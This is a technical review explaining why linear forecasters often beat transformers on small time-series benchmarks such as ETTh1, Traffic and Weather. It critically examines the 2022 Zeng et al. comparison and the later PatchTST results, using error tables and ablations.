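# Why transformers often lose to linear models on small time-series forecasting datasets

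## The forecasting task, the two kinds of model, and what counts as small

Time-series forecasting means predicting a quantity's future values from its past values, as when a grid operator estimates next week's electricity demand from last month's meter readings. For most of its history the field relied on statistical models with few adjustable numbers. Around 2019 researchers began to apply transformers, the neural networks behind large language models, which often have millions. On many small datasets transformers forecast less accurately than linear models, which predict with a fixed weighted sum of past values. This is surprising because transformers can respond to patterns that no such sum can capture. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, found one-layer linear models more accurate than five transformers on nine public datasets,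 and linear models have stayed competitive on those datasets since. There are several possible explanations, and more than one could be true: the datasets may hold too little information to train a transformer, training may be unstable, attention (the transformer's central mechanism) may suit such data badly, the data may be so nearly linear that nothing else remains to learn, or the comparisons may have been unfair.

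Traditional statistical methods had already proved more accurate than popular machine-learning methods at every horizon in 2018, when Spyros Makridakis and colleagues compared them on 1,045 monthly series from the M3 forecasting competition. In the M4 competition that year, which used 100,000 series, none of the six pure machine-learning entries beat a plain average of three exponential-smoothing forecasts (weighted averages that favour recent values). However, the winning entry combined exponential smoothing with a neural network.

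### The task

Nearly all the studies in this debate use the set-up that *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada, 2026) describes in detail. A dataset is a table with one row per time step and one column per channel. A channel is one of the variables recorded together, such as a single customer's electricity use. The model takes the last L values of each channel (the look-back window) and forecasts the next H steps (the horizon). The usual horizons are 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps, or four days to a month of hourly data.

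Most models predict all H values at once, which is called direct multi-step forecasting. The older method predicts one step, feeds the prediction back in and repeats. Zeng and colleagues note that its forecasts have lower variance. But its errors accumulate, so it works best over short horizons and with a very accurate one-step model.

Training examples come from sliding a window of L + H steps along the record, one step at a time. Researchers split the record chronologically: the earliest part for training, the next for validation (deciding when to stop training and which settings to keep) and the last for testing. They also standardise each channel, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed on the training part alone. The usual score is the mean squared error (MSE) on these standardised values. For one window with C channels it is

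MSE = (1 / CH) Σ (ŷ − y)²

where ŷ is the forecast, y the true value, and the sum runs over all channels and all H steps. The reported figure averages this over the test windows, and lower is better. A model that always forecast the training mean would score about 1 if the test period resembled the training period.

### The linear forecaster

The simplest model for this task multiplies the window by a matrix. Write x for the L past values of one channel and y for the H forecasts. Then

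y = Wx + b

where W has H rows and L columns and b is a list of H constants. Each row of W expresses one future step as a weighted sum of the past values. With L = 336 (two weeks of hours) and H = 96, W holds L × H = 32,256 weights and b adds another 96. At L = H = 720 the total is 519,120.

Such a matrix works well on periodic data. To forecast 3 p.m. tomorrow, a row can have a weight of 1/14 on the 3 p.m. value from each of the past fourteen days and zero everywhere else, which reduces the noise from individual days by averaging. The weights stay fixed after training, so the value from 24 hours ago gets the same weight in a heatwave as in an ordinary week.

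Zeng and colleagues apply one W to every channel separately, which makes their model channel-independent. A matrix linking every channel's past to every channel's future would need C² times as many weights, or about 1.58 million for a seven-channel dataset at the window lengths above. Sharing W also lets every channel serve as extra training data for the same weights, as Ait Yahia and colleagues point out. However, the model cannot use one channel to forecast another.

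Many forecasters, transformers included, add a step called instance normalisation. Standardisation uses one mean and one standard deviation for the whole record, and real series drift away from both. Instance normalisation subtracts each window's own mean μ, divides by its own standard deviation σ, forecasts from the result, and then restores both:

ŷ = σ f((x − μ) / σ) + μ

The model f then only has to learn how a series moves relative to its recent level. If f is linear and the step removes only the mean, the whole forecaster is still a weighted sum plus a constant. Dividing by σ means the forecaster is no longer strictly linear, because σ depends on the window, but doubling every value in the window still doubles the forecast. Researchers still classify such models as linear.

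### Self-attention

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a model for machine translation. It operates on tokens, which in language are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the original). Self-attention lets every token draw information from every other.

Three learned matrices turn each token's vector into three new ones: a query, a key and a value. To update token i, the layer takes the dot product of i's query with the key of every token j, which gives a high score when the two vectors are long and point the same way. It divides the scores by √d, where d is the length of a key, because very large scores would leave the next step almost no gradient to train on. That next step is the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

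aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

With two tokens and scaled scores of 2 and 0, the weights would be 0.88 and 0.12. The new vector for token i is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. A layer runs several of these calculations in parallel with different matrices (eight "heads" in the original translation model), combines the results, and passes each token through a small feed-forward network. That model stacks six such layers to process the input and six more to produce the output.

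Self-attention does not depend on the order of the tokens, so shuffling them leaves each token's output unchanged. Vaswani and colleagues therefore add a position encoding, a pattern of sine and cosine values that differs by position, to every token's vector. Researchers disagree about whether this is enough for forecasting. Zeng and colleagues argue that a sentence keeps much of its meaning when shuffled, but that order is what matters most in a series of bare numbers, and that position encodings preserve only some of it.

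Attention and the linear forecaster both compute weighted sums. As Chen and Wang (2026) explain in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, a linear autoregression has constant coefficients, while attention weights change with the observed window even though the trained parameters stay fixed. Given inflation, output growth and interest rates, an attention model can weight past dates differently depending on the recent path of all three. Similarly, an attention model forecasting demand could give more weight to last Sunday's readings when this morning's look like a holiday's.

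The drawback of that flexibility is that training must find a rule for producing weights instead of the weights themselves. One input-reading layer at the original transformer's width holds about 3.1 million weights, nearly a hundred times the 32,256 in the linear example, although many forecasting transformers are much narrower. Vaswani and colleagues trained on similarly large datasets, with 4.5 million sentence pairs for English to German and 36 million for English to French.

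### What a token is in a time series

A time series has no words, so the designer of a transformer must decide what to treat as a token. *A Closer Look at Transformers for Time Series Forecasting* (Chen, Céspedes and Barnaghi, 2025) distinguishes point-wise, patch-wise and variate-wise tokens. A two-week window from a seven-channel hourly dataset illustrates how this choice changes what attention compares.

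Point-wise models treat each time step as a token, giving 336 tokens that each hold the seven readings from one hour. According to *EMAformer* (2025), the early forecasting transformers worked this way. Attention compares 336 × 336 = 112,896 pairs of tokens, and one hour's readings mean little on their own.

A patch is a run of consecutive time steps treated as one token. With 16-hour patches, the same window becomes 21 tokens per channel, which form 441 pairs. PatchTST, introduced in *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* (2022), combines patches with channel independence. The survey *Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) credits this combination with preserving local patterns and letting the model use a longer history.

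Variate-wise models such as iTransformer turn each channel's whole window into one token, so seven channels give seven tokens and 49 pairs. Attention mixes information across channels, while the non-attention layers that encode and process each channel handle all patterns over time. A comparison between "transformers" and linear models can therefore include networks that use attention for different purposes, and a defect in one design may not affect the others.

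### The nine benchmark datasets

Most of the debate has relied on nine public datasets. Zeng and colleagues list the datasets' lengths and channels, and *Adaptive Patching Is Harder Than It Looks For Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) gives the training portions for eight of them. The last column below shows each training portion divided by 432, the length of one window with L = 336 and H = 96.

| Dataset | What it records | Time steps | Channels | Interval | Training steps | Windows without overlap, per channel |
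|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, ETTh2 | Load and oil temperature of electricity transformers | 17,420 each | 7 | 1 hour | 8,640 | 20 |
| ETTm1, ETTm2 | The same quantities, sampled more often | 69,680 each | 7 | 15 minutes | 34,560 | 80 |
| Electricity | Consumption of 321 customers | 26,304 | 321 | 1 hour | 18,412 | 42 |
| Traffic | Road occupancy on San Francisco freeways | 17,544 | 862 | 1 hour | 12,280 | 28 |
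| Weather | Air temperature, humidity and other readings in Germany | 52,696 | 21 | 10 minutes | 36,887 | 85 |
| Exchange-Rate | Currencies of eight countries | 7,588 | 8 | 1 day | 5,311 | 12 |
| ILI | US patients with influenza-like illness | 966 | 7 | 1 week | – | – |

The summary table in Zeng and colleagues lists a sampling interval of 5 minutes for the two ETTm sets, but the paper's data description and later sources give 15. The ETT benchmarks use only the first 20 months of the recordings. ILI is so short that researchers forecast just 24 to 60 weeks ahead, and the entire record contains only sixteen non-overlapping 60-week stretches.

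### Three meanings of small

In the plainest sense, a dataset is small when the recording is short. ETTh1 trains on 8,640 hours, or twelve months of thirty days. A 432-hour window can start at 8,640 − 432 + 1 = 8,209 positions, which gives 8,209 training examples per channel. But neighbouring examples share 431 of their 432 values, and only 20 windows fit without overlapping. At a forecast horizon of 720 hours, the number of examples falls to 7,585 and the number of non-overlapping windows to eight.

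The larger count flatters the dataset and the smaller one is too harsh, because a window shifted by half a day does contain some new information. The useful quantity is the effective sample size, meaning the number of independent examples that would carry as much information as the overlapping ones. It has no single definition. Gahtan and Bronstein (2025), in *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks*, use a classical approximation for a series whose correlation with itself decays as ρᵏ over k steps:

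N_eff ≈ N (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

At ρ = 0.8, a record of 8,640 values is equivalent to 960 independent ones; at ρ = 0.95, to about 220. These figures are only illustrative for ETTh1 because the formula ignores daily cycles. Gahtan and Bronstein also count windows more strictly, keeping only examples far enough apart to be nearly independent. In their worked case, this reduces about 18,000 overlapping examples with a 32-step look-back to about 230. That count is conservative because the proof technique discards all the examples in between.

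The effective amount of data also depends on what the model has to learn. Twelve months of hourly readings contain 360 daily cycles, 51 weekly ones and a single winter, so they cover daily patterns well but seasonal ones poorly. Finer sampling does not help. The ETTm sets have four times as many rows as the ETTh sets but span the same twelve months. The Weather dataset has even more rows, but its training set covers only about 256 days of 2020, from January to mid-September, and its test set covers roughly the last ten weeks of the year.

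The test data are also short. ETTh1's test set has 2,880 hours, enough for thirty non-overlapping windows of 96 hours or four of 720. Shi, Zhang and Shi (2026), in *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests*, simulated the effect of overlapping windows in classification. With 75% overlap, statistical tests that assumed independence gave false positives 16.9% of the time, against 7.2% for a method that allowed for the dependence. Forecasting windows overlap far more, so a gap of one or two percent between two models on ETTh1 is weak evidence by itself that one is better.

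A dataset can also be small because it has few channels. Traffic's training record is only about 40% longer than ETTh1's, but it covers 862 sensors. With the same window length, a channel-independent model gets about 10.2 million training windows from Traffic and 57,463 from ETTh1. Readings from road sensors in one region rise and fall together, so they contain less information than 862 independent recordings would, though the extra sensors probably still add a good deal. *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* treats Weather, Traffic and Electricity as the larger datasets, on which models are less prone to overfitting (learning the noise in the training data), and considers its results on them more convincing.

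Finally, a model can learn little from a long record with many channels if the future barely depends on the past. Feng, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Model Ranking*, define predictability as one minus the ratio of the lowest achievable MSE to the variance of the future values. A score of 1 means the past determines the future exactly, and 0 means it does not help predict the average outcome. The lowest achievable error is unknown for real data, so they estimate how much of the variation a linear function of the past could explain. With look-back and horizon both at 96 steps, the estimates are 0.751 for Electricity, 0.590 for ETTm1, 0.422 for ETTh1, 0.345 for Weather and 0.305 for ETTh2. Weather scores close to ETTh2 despite having four times the training rows and three times the channels. The method counts any non-linear structure as noise, so a dataset with a low score may still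 contain structure that a transformer could learn. On Weather and ETTh2, most of the variation is either unpredictable or beyond the reach of a linear model, and a flexible model trained on few independent examples will have trouble separating the two.

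## The 2022 comparison that put linear models ahead

Between 2019 and 2022, researchers published several transformers for long-horizon forecasting, each with lower reported errors than its predecessors. One of them, Informer, won a best-paper award at the AAAI conference in 2021. Zeng and colleagues then tested five of these models against their own linear forecasters. Their paper, which AAAI published in 2023, contains a table of forecast errors and a set of diagnostic tests that are meant to explain the errors but are weaker evidence than the table.

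### The five transformers

Standard self-attention compares every pair of time steps, so doubling the window quadruples the computation. All five models are designed to reduce this computation, and the later ones also use ideas from classical time-series analysis.

In LogTrans (2019), each time step attends only to a few earlier ones, at exponentially growing distances. *Two Steps Forward and One Behind* (Ughi, Lomurno and Matteucci, 2023) explains that LogTrans also computes queries and keys from short stretches of the series instead of single points, which makes it less vulnerable to one odd reading.

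*Informer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) builds on the finding that a few query-key pairs in trained transformers receive most of the attention. A query that spreads its attention evenly over all keys only computes an average, so skipping it loses little. Informer ranks queries by the gap between their largest and their mean dot product, estimated from a random sample of pairs, and computes attention only for the top c ln L, where L is the window length. With the paper's setting of c = 5 and a 96-step window, that is about 23 of the 96 queries. Informer also halves the sequence length between layers and outputs the whole forecast in one pass.

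Autoformer (2021) replaces attention with a search for the time lags at which the series best matches a shifted copy of itself, and combines the stretches at those lags. Inside the network, it repeatedly splits the series into a moving average, called the trend, and a remainder, called the seasonal part. Pyraformer (2022) applies attention over a pyramid of progressively coarser time scales.

The most accurate of the five was FEDformer (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2022), which kept Autoformer's split into trend and remainder but moved the rest of the calculation to the frequency domain. In the version that Zeng's group tested, each layer takes a Fourier transform, keeps a random selection of frequencies (64 by default), multiplies them by learned weights and transforms back. This step replaces self-attention, and the network compares queries with keys only in the link between its input-reading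 and output-producing halves. The tested version therefore has no self-attention in the usual sense, which matters for any conclusion about attention drawn from its results.

### A suspicion about earlier victories

Zeng and colleagues noticed that the papers introducing these models had compared them only with non-transformers that forecast one step at a time, which is a handicap over long horizons. Most of the new transformers used direct multi-step forecasting, and Zeng's group suspected that much of the reported improvement came from this rather than from attention.

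Results in the Informer paper fit the suspicion. The paper gave LogTrans the same output stage as Informer, which forecasts in one pass, but left Reformer, another low-cost transformer, to forecast step by step. In predicting ETTh1's oil temperature 720 hours ahead, Informer had an MSE of 0.269, LogTrans 0.273, a version of Informer with ordinary attention 0.257, and Reformer 2.112. The type of attention made almost no difference among the three models that forecast in one pass.

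In a more controlled experiment in the same paper, Zhou and colleagues switched one version of Informer from one-pass to step-by-step output and changed nothing else. At a horizon of 336 hours the error barely changed (0.207 for one pass, 0.201 for step by step), but at 480 hours it nearly doubled, from 0.198 to 0.392. Accumulating errors can evidently make a long forecast much less accurate. However, Reformer's error was already 1.860 at 336 hours, so it probably had other problems too.

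### Three linear models and one that learns nothing

To test their suspicion, Zeng and colleagues built the simplest direct forecaster they could, in three channel-independent versions.

*Linear* is the plain weighted sum from the previous section:

ŷ = Wx

*DLinear* borrows Autoformer's decomposition. It computes a 25-step moving average t of the window, applies one matrix to this trend and another to what is left, and adds the results:

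ŷ = W₁t + W₂(x − t)

*NLinear* subtracts the last value in the window, x_L, from every value, and adds it back at the end:

ŷ = W(x − x_L) + x_L

Like instance normalisation, NLinear helps when a series' level drifts. Suppose a model trains on oil temperatures around 20 degrees and then has to forecast temperatures around 10. Linear has fitted its weights only to the old level, and any bias in them carries into the forecast. NLinear instead forecasts the change from the latest reading. The paper reports clear shifts of this kind between the training and test portions of ETTh1, ETTh2 and ILI. DLinear differs less from Linear than it appears to, because a moving average is itself a weighted sum and Linear could in principle learn the same forecasts.

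They also included a baseline with no training at all, *Repeat*, which forecasts that every future value will equal the last one observed.

### The results

The table gives the MSE at the shortest horizon for each dataset, which is 24 weeks for ILI and 96 steps for the others.

| Dataset | Linear | DLinear | NLinear | FEDformer | Autoformer | Informer | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.141 | 0.193 | 0.201 | 0.274 | 1.588 |
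| Traffic | 0.410 | 0.410 | 0.410 | 0.587 | 0.613 | 0.719 | 2.723 |
| Weather | 0.176 | 0.176 | 0.182 | 0.217 | 0.266 | 0.300 | 0.259 |
| Exchange-Rate | 0.082 | 0.081 | 0.089 | 0.148 | 0.197 | 0.847 | 0.081 |
| ILI | 1.947 | 2.215 | 1.683 | 3.228 | 3.483 | 5.764 | 6.587 |
| ETTh1 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.374 | 0.376 | 0.449 | 0.865 | 1.295 |
| ETTh2 | 0.288 | 0.289 | 0.277 | 0.346 | 0.358 | 3.755 | 0.432 |
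| ETTm1 | 0.308 | 0.299 | 0.306 | 0.379 | 0.505 | 0.672 | 1.214 |
| ETTm2 | 0.168 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.203 | 0.255 | 0.365 | 0.266 |

The best linear model has 27% less error than FEDformer on Electricity and 45% less on Exchange-Rate. On ETTh1 the two are effectively tied. NLinear has a lower MSE than FEDformer in all 36 combinations of the nine datasets and four horizons, DLinear in 35, and Linear in 33.

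Pyraformer's listed MSE of 1.420 on ILI at 24 weeks, which would beat all the linear models, is almost certainly a misprint. The mean absolute error listed beside it is 2.012, and a mean absolute error cannot exceed the square root of the MSE, which here would be 1.19. Pyraformer's other MSEs on ILI are all above 7.

The linear models are also far smaller and faster. With L = 96 and H = 720 on Electricity, DLinear has 139,700 parameters and FEDformer has 20.68 million, about 148 times as many. DLinear produces a forecast in 0.4 milliseconds and FEDformer in 40.5. An ordinary transformer with a one-pass output stage takes 26.8 milliseconds, less than Informer (49.3), Autoformer (164.1) or FEDformer, so at this length the techniques for reducing attention's computation mostly made the models slower. Pyraformer is faster at 3.4 milliseconds, but 236.7 million of its 241.4 million parameters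 are in a linear output layer.

On Exchange-Rate, Repeat ties with DLinear at 96 days (0.081) and 336 days (0.305). At 720 days Repeat's error is 0.823, which is lower than Linear's (0.964) and NLinear's (1.033), and only DLinear does better (0.643). The linear models therefore learned almost nothing about exchange rates beyond the fact that tomorrow's rate will be close to today's, and the transformers failed to learn even that. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the transformers had fitted sudden random changes in the training data and so predicted trends that did not occur. The dataset is good evidence that these transformers can do worse than repeating the last value, but it does little to show that linear models forecast well.

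In the table above, the naive Repeat forecast also beats Informer on Weather, ETTh2 and ETTm2. Ughi and colleagues used a different baseline, which copies the previous H values instead of repeating the last one, and measured mean absolute error. Informer lost to it in 11 of 24 settings, including every horizon on ETTh1. Beating Informer is therefore weak evidence that a linear model forecasts well, and the comparison with FEDformer is the one that matters.

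The results fit the original suspicion that direct forecasting drove the earlier gains, but they do not isolate its effect, because Zeng's group did not also test a linear model that forecasts step by step. The closest substitute is a comparison across papers. ARIMA, a classical linear method that forecasts one step at a time, had an MSE of 0.659 on ETTh1's oil temperature at 720 hours in the Informer paper, while NLinear had 0.080 in the 2022 comparison. The set-ups were not identical, since Informer's own score on this task was 0.269 in the first paper and 0.183 in the second. But differences of that size are unlikely to explain an eightfold gap between two linear methods.

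### Unequal windows and a choice of three

In the main comparison, the linear models had a look-back window of 336 steps and the transformers had 96. Zeng and colleagues state this in an appendix and explain that they wanted to compare each at its best, since linear models underfit when the window is short and transformers tend to overfit when it is long. They copied most of the transformer results from the FEDformer paper, where 96 was the standard setting, and ran only Pyraformer themselves.

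On hourly data, a 336-hour window covers two full weeks, so a linear model forecasting Monday morning's traffic can draw on two earlier Monday mornings. The transformers' 96-hour window covers only four days and may not include a Monday. The transformers also received the date and time as inputs, so they could identify that they were forecasting a Monday, but they couldn't see the previous Monday's traffic if it fell outside the window.

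As a partial check, the paper also reports results on two datasets for Linear trained with a 96-step window, the same length as FEDformer's. On ETTh1, Linear's errors at the four horizons were 0.400, 0.438, 0.479 and 0.515, all higher than FEDformer's 0.376, 0.420, 0.459 and 0.506. On Exchange-Rate, Linear's errors were still at least a third lower than FEDformer's.

On Weather, the longer window explains part of DLinear's lead. *TimePerceiver* (2025) gives DLinear's errors with a 96-step window as 0.237 at H = 192 and 0.283 at H = 336. FEDformer's published errors are 0.276 and 0.339, so DLinear still leads by 14% and 17%, compared with 20% and 22% with the longer window. The extra history accounts for roughly a quarter to a third of the gap on Weather, all of it on ETTh1, and little or none on Exchange-Rate.

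Comparing models with different input windows is fair when the goal is to choose a forecaster, because each model should get the window that suits it, and being able to use two weeks of history is a real advantage. But explaining why transformers lose requires equal inputs, because otherwise the effect of having more history can be mistaken for an effect of architecture.

The second problem is that the headline improvements, reported as 20% to 50% in most cases, compare the best of the three linear models with the best transformer, separately for each setting. Nobody can know in advance which linear model will do best on the test data. On ETTh2 at H = 720, DLinear, the version that later papers most often adopted as a baseline, has an error of 0.605, compared with 0.463 for FEDformer and 0.394 for NLinear. On Exchange-Rate at the same horizon, DLinear's error is 46% below FEDformer's, while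 NLinear's is only 14% below. Selecting the best linear model for each setting therefore inflates the margins, but NLinear alone still beats the best transformer in all 36 settings.

FEDformer comes in two versions, one based on Fourier transforms and one on wavelets, which represent short-lived patterns better. Zeng and colleagues tested only the Fourier version, which they described as more accurate. But in Zhou and colleagues' earlier published results, the wavelet version was better at every horizon on Electricity, Exchange-Rate, Traffic and ILI. Using the wavelet version instead halves NLinear's lead on ILI at 24 weeks, from 48% to 24%, though NLinear is still more accurate in every setting on those four datasets.

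The claim that linear models win "in all cases" does not hold for single-channel forecasting. The appendix gives results for 16 such settings on the ETT datasets. NLinear has the lowest error in 12, ties in one and loses in three, two of them to LogTrans, the oldest of the five transformers.

### Longer and older windows

The first diagnostic test varied the look-back window, because a model that can extract useful patterns from history should improve, or at least not get worse, when given more of it. Zeng and colleagues trained every model on the hourly datasets with windows from 24 to 720 steps. As the window grew, the linear models' errors fell substantially on most datasets. The transformers' errors stayed level, fluctuated or rose. On Exchange-Rate, longer windows did not help the linear models either.

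"Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?" concludes that transformers fit noise when given a longer window. That is plausible, but test error can also be high because a model fails to fit even its training data, and the two problems call for opposite remedies. Comparing training and test errors would distinguish them. The models also kept their default settings, which their designers had chosen for other window lengths.

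The Informer paper contains contrary evidence. Lengthening the input from 336 to 1,440 hours reduced Informer's error on ETTh1's oil temperature from 0.249 to 0.216 at a horizon of 336 hours. This does not strictly conflict with the 2022 results, because Zhou and colleagues were forecasting a single channel with a smaller version of the model. But it does suggest that some transformers can use a long history in some conditions, and PatchTST soon provided stronger evidence of this.

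In a related test, FEDformer and Autoformer forecast the same 720 hours from either the 96 hours immediately before or the 96 hours before those. Without the most recent four days, FEDformer's error rose only slightly, from 0.251 to 0.265 on Electricity and from 0.631 to 0.645 on Traffic. Autoformer's rose from 0.255 to 0.287 on Electricity and did not rise on Traffic. Zeng and colleagues infer that the models pick up only general features such as trend and periodicity, which need few parameters to describe. But 96 hours is four days, so the daily cycle was in the same position in both windows. The latest few days may also matter little to any model forecasting a month ahead, and the test included no linear model for comparison.

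### Shuffling the input

Zeng and colleagues attribute the transformers' poor results mainly to attention losing some of the order of its input, even with position encodings. A linear forecaster avoids this problem because each position in the window has its own weight.

*Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* tested whether the models rely on the order of their input by shuffling the values in the window before the model processed them and, in a milder version, by swapping the window's two halves. A model that relies on order should get much worse. The table shows the average rise in error over four horizons, with five runs for each.

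| | Linear | FEDformer | Autoformer | Informer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange-Rate, shuffled | 27.3% | −0.1% | 0.1% | −0.1% |
| Exchange-Rate, halves swapped | 46.8% | 0.2% | 1.1% | −0.2% |
| ETTh1, shuffled | 81.1% | 73.3% | 56.9% | 2.0% |
| ETTh1, halves swapped | 4.8% | 3.4% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

Reordering the input has no effect on the transformers' accuracy on Exchange-Rate. Repeat does well on this dataset, so the likely reason is that nearly all the useful information is in the last value, and the transformers, unlike Linear, never learned to put their weight there. Swapping the halves of the input increases Linear's error more than shuffling does because it always puts an old value last.

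On ETTh1, by contrast, shuffling the input hurts FEDformer nearly as much as Linear, so FEDformer was clearly using the order of its inputs. Swapping the two halves of the input hardly affects any model, since each half is a whole number of days and the daily cycle stays in place. The paper attributes FEDformer's and Autoformer's sensitivity to shuffling to components borrowed from time-series analysis. This is reasonable, since both models replaced standard self-attention with operations that depend on order.

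That leaves Informer as the only model in the test with something close to ordinary attention. Shuffling barely changed its errors on ETTh1, but this is weak support for the argument because the errors were high to begin with. At H = 96 Informer scored 0.974 unshuffled and 0.971 shuffled, about what a model would get by always forecasting the training mean. At H = 720 it scored 2.720. Shuffling can't remove knowledge of order from a model that has learned almost nothing, and the test doesn't show whether attention was the reason it learned so little.

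In another of the paper's experiments, however, removing Informer's position encodings raised its error on Traffic from 0.719 to 1.035 at H = 96 and from 0.864 to 1.472 at H = 720, so Informer was getting a good deal of useful information from them on that dataset. Attention may still lose some of the order, as Zeng and colleagues maintain, but these experiments do not measure how much is lost or how much of the gap with linear models that loss explains.

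### Reducing Informer to a single layer

The most direct test of attention simplified Informer in three stages, with a 96-step window throughout. The first stage replaced each attention layer with a linear layer, whose weights stay fixed after training. The second removed the feed-forward layers and other components, leaving only the embedding (the step that turns each time point into a vector) and a linear layer. The third removed the embedding, which left the Linear model.

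| | Informer | Attention replaced | Embedding and linear layer | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, H = 96 | 0.865 | 0.613 | 0.454 | 0.400 |
| ETTh1, H = 720 | 1.181 | 0.902 | 1.051 | 0.515 |
| Exchange-Rate, H = 96 | 0.847 | 1.003 | 0.173 | 0.084 |
| Exchange-Rate, H = 720 | 2.478 | 2.102 | 2.026 | 0.763 |

Simplifying the model clearly reduced the error overall, but less steadily than Zeng and colleagues say, because not every step helped. Replacing attention reduced the error by 17% to 29% on ETTh1, depending on the horizon. On Exchange-Rate at H = 96, it increased the error, and nearly all the improvement came from removing the other components. At H = 720, the last step, removing the embedding, produced the largest gain on both datasets.

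That last step, deleting Informer's embedding, also makes the model channel-independent, because the embedding blends all the channels at each time point into one vector. Much of the apparent benefit of simplicity could therefore come from treating channels separately. The experiment shows that attention was not helping Informer on ETTh1, but it gives no reason to think attention was the main defect. The result also may not carry over to better models, since Informer was among the weakest in the study.

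### Training on less data

The final test is the most relevant to small datasets. Zeng and colleagues anticipated the objection that transformers lose because the benchmarks are too small for them. They reasoned that, if this were true, training on less data should increase the errors. They trained FEDformer and Autoformer on one year of the Traffic dataset (8,760 hours) and compared the errors with those from the full training set of about 12,280 hours.

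| | FEDformer, full | FEDformer, one year | Autoformer, full | Autoformer, one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H = 96 | 0.587 | 0.568 | 0.613 | 0.594 |
| H = 192 | 0.604 | 0.584 | 0.616 | 0.621 |
| H = 336 | 0.621 | 0.601 | 0.622 | 0.621 |
| H = 720 | 0.626 | 0.608 | 0.660 | 0.650 |

The error fell in seven of the eight cases. The authors suggest that a complete year has clearer temporal patterns than a longer but incomplete period. They do not recommend using less data, but they conclude in the published version that "the training data scale is not the limiting reason" for the transformers' performance.

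The experiment is much too narrow to support that conclusion. It removed 29% of the training data, reducing the number of non-overlapping windows of 96 + 96 hours from 63 per channel to 45. A model that has too little data with 45 windows could easily still have too little with 63. Language models improve over increases in data of a thousandfold or more, and the effect of a change of less than a third would be hard to detect in them too. Traffic is also an odd choice for testing the effect of scarce data, because its 862 channels make it one of the largest of the nine datasets.

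The differences of about 0.02 are uncertain. The full-data errors match the FEDformer paper's published figures to the last digit, so the 2022 comparison probably reused them and trained only the one-year models. If so, some of the apparent gain could come from a different run or slightly different settings. A proper test would vary the amount of data over a wide range and train a linear model on the same portions, to see whether the gap between it and the transformers closes as data grow.

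The main results contain one hint that scarce data is not the whole explanation. FEDformer trails the best linear model by 30% on Traffic and 27% on Electricity, which have hundreds of channels each, and by less than 1% on ETTh1, which has seven. If scarce data were the only cause, the gap should be widest on the datasets with the least data. But the unequal windows make this evidence hard to interpret too, because traffic and electricity use follow a weekly cycle that only the linear models' window was long enough to contain.

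Results on a short dataset outside the nine benchmarks are also hard to fit to a simple rule. Ughi and colleagues used a single-channel series of 7,360 daily temperatures from Milan and tuned the length of the input window. Informer, which did poorly on ETTh1, came within 0.003 of NLinear's mean absolute error at three of the four horizons. FEDformer beat NLinear at 720 days (0.271 against 0.295), but at 336 days its error was 0.584, about twice NLinear's. FEDformer's uneven results could come from too little data or from unstable training.

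## Later benchmark comparisons and how their set-up affects the ranking

The transformers that lost to linear models in 2022 mixed all the channels, and most treated each time step as a token. Later that year, Yuqi Nie and colleagues changed both in PatchTST, the model introduced in *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words*. PatchTST had lower errors than DLinear on nearly every benchmark, and it became a standard baseline in later comparisons.

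### PatchTST

PatchTST forecasts each channel separately with shared weights, as Zeng's linear models do. It applies instance normalisation to the window and cuts it into patches of 16 steps that start 8 steps apart, so neighbouring patches overlap by half. With eight copies of the last value added at the end, a 336-step window gives

N = ⌊(336 − 16) / 8⌋ + 2 = 42 patches.

A learned matrix turns the 16 values in each patch into a vector, and the model adds a learned position encoding. The 42 vectors pass through a transformer encoder with ordinary self-attention, without the shortcuts of Informer or FEDformer. The model then joins the output vectors end to end and multiplies the result by one matrix to get all H forecasts. This matrix has separate weights for every patch position, much as a linear forecaster has separate weights for every time step.

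In a case study on Traffic at H = 96, with channel independence but single-step tokens, lengthening the window from 96 to 336 hours reduced the error from 0.518 to 0.397. Taking every fourth value from a 380-hour window kept the number of tokens at 96 and still reduced the error to 0.447, so the gain came partly from older history and not only from extra tokens. Grouping the 336 hours into patches reduced the error from 0.397 to 0.367 and made training 22 times faster. On Traffic, Electricity and Weather, PatchTST's error kept falling as the window grew. Evidently some transformers can use a longer history, although the ones that Zeng and colleagues tested could not.

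Nie's group also removed each of the two changes in turn. The table gives the MSE at H = 96 with a 336-step window. The dash marks a model that ran out of memory.

| | Both changes | Channel independence only | Patches only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.367 | 0.397 | 0.595 | – |
| Electricity | 0.130 | 0.136 | 0.196 | 0.205 |
| Weather | 0.152 | 0.164 | 0.168 | 0.177 |

Most of the patched model's gains on Traffic and Electricity came from channel independence. Without it, the model scored 0.595 on Traffic, slightly worse than FEDformer's 0.576 in the same paper. Much of the transformers' deficit in 2022 may therefore have come from mixing channels, which the linear models avoided. This fits the Informer experiment, in which removing the channel-mixing embedding brought some of the largest gains.

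PatchTST improved again when Nie's group trained it to fill in hidden patches of the same dataset before training it to forecast. With a 512-step window, this reduced the error on Traffic from 0.360 to 0.352 and on Weather from 0.149 to 0.144. The gains are small, but they required no new data, so ordinary training had left some of the information in the dataset unused.

### PatchTST's lead by dataset

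In *Self-Supervised Learning for Time Series*, Eefsen, Larsen and colleagues (2024) list an error of 0.360 for PatchTST on Traffic at H = 96, against 0.410 for both DLinear and NLinear. That version of PatchTST used 512 hours of history, while the linear models used 336. With the same 336-hour window, PatchTST's error is 0.367, and its lead shrinks from 12% to 10.5%. Ait Yahia and colleagues fitted a linear map exactly, using a 720-hour window, and got an error of 0.385.

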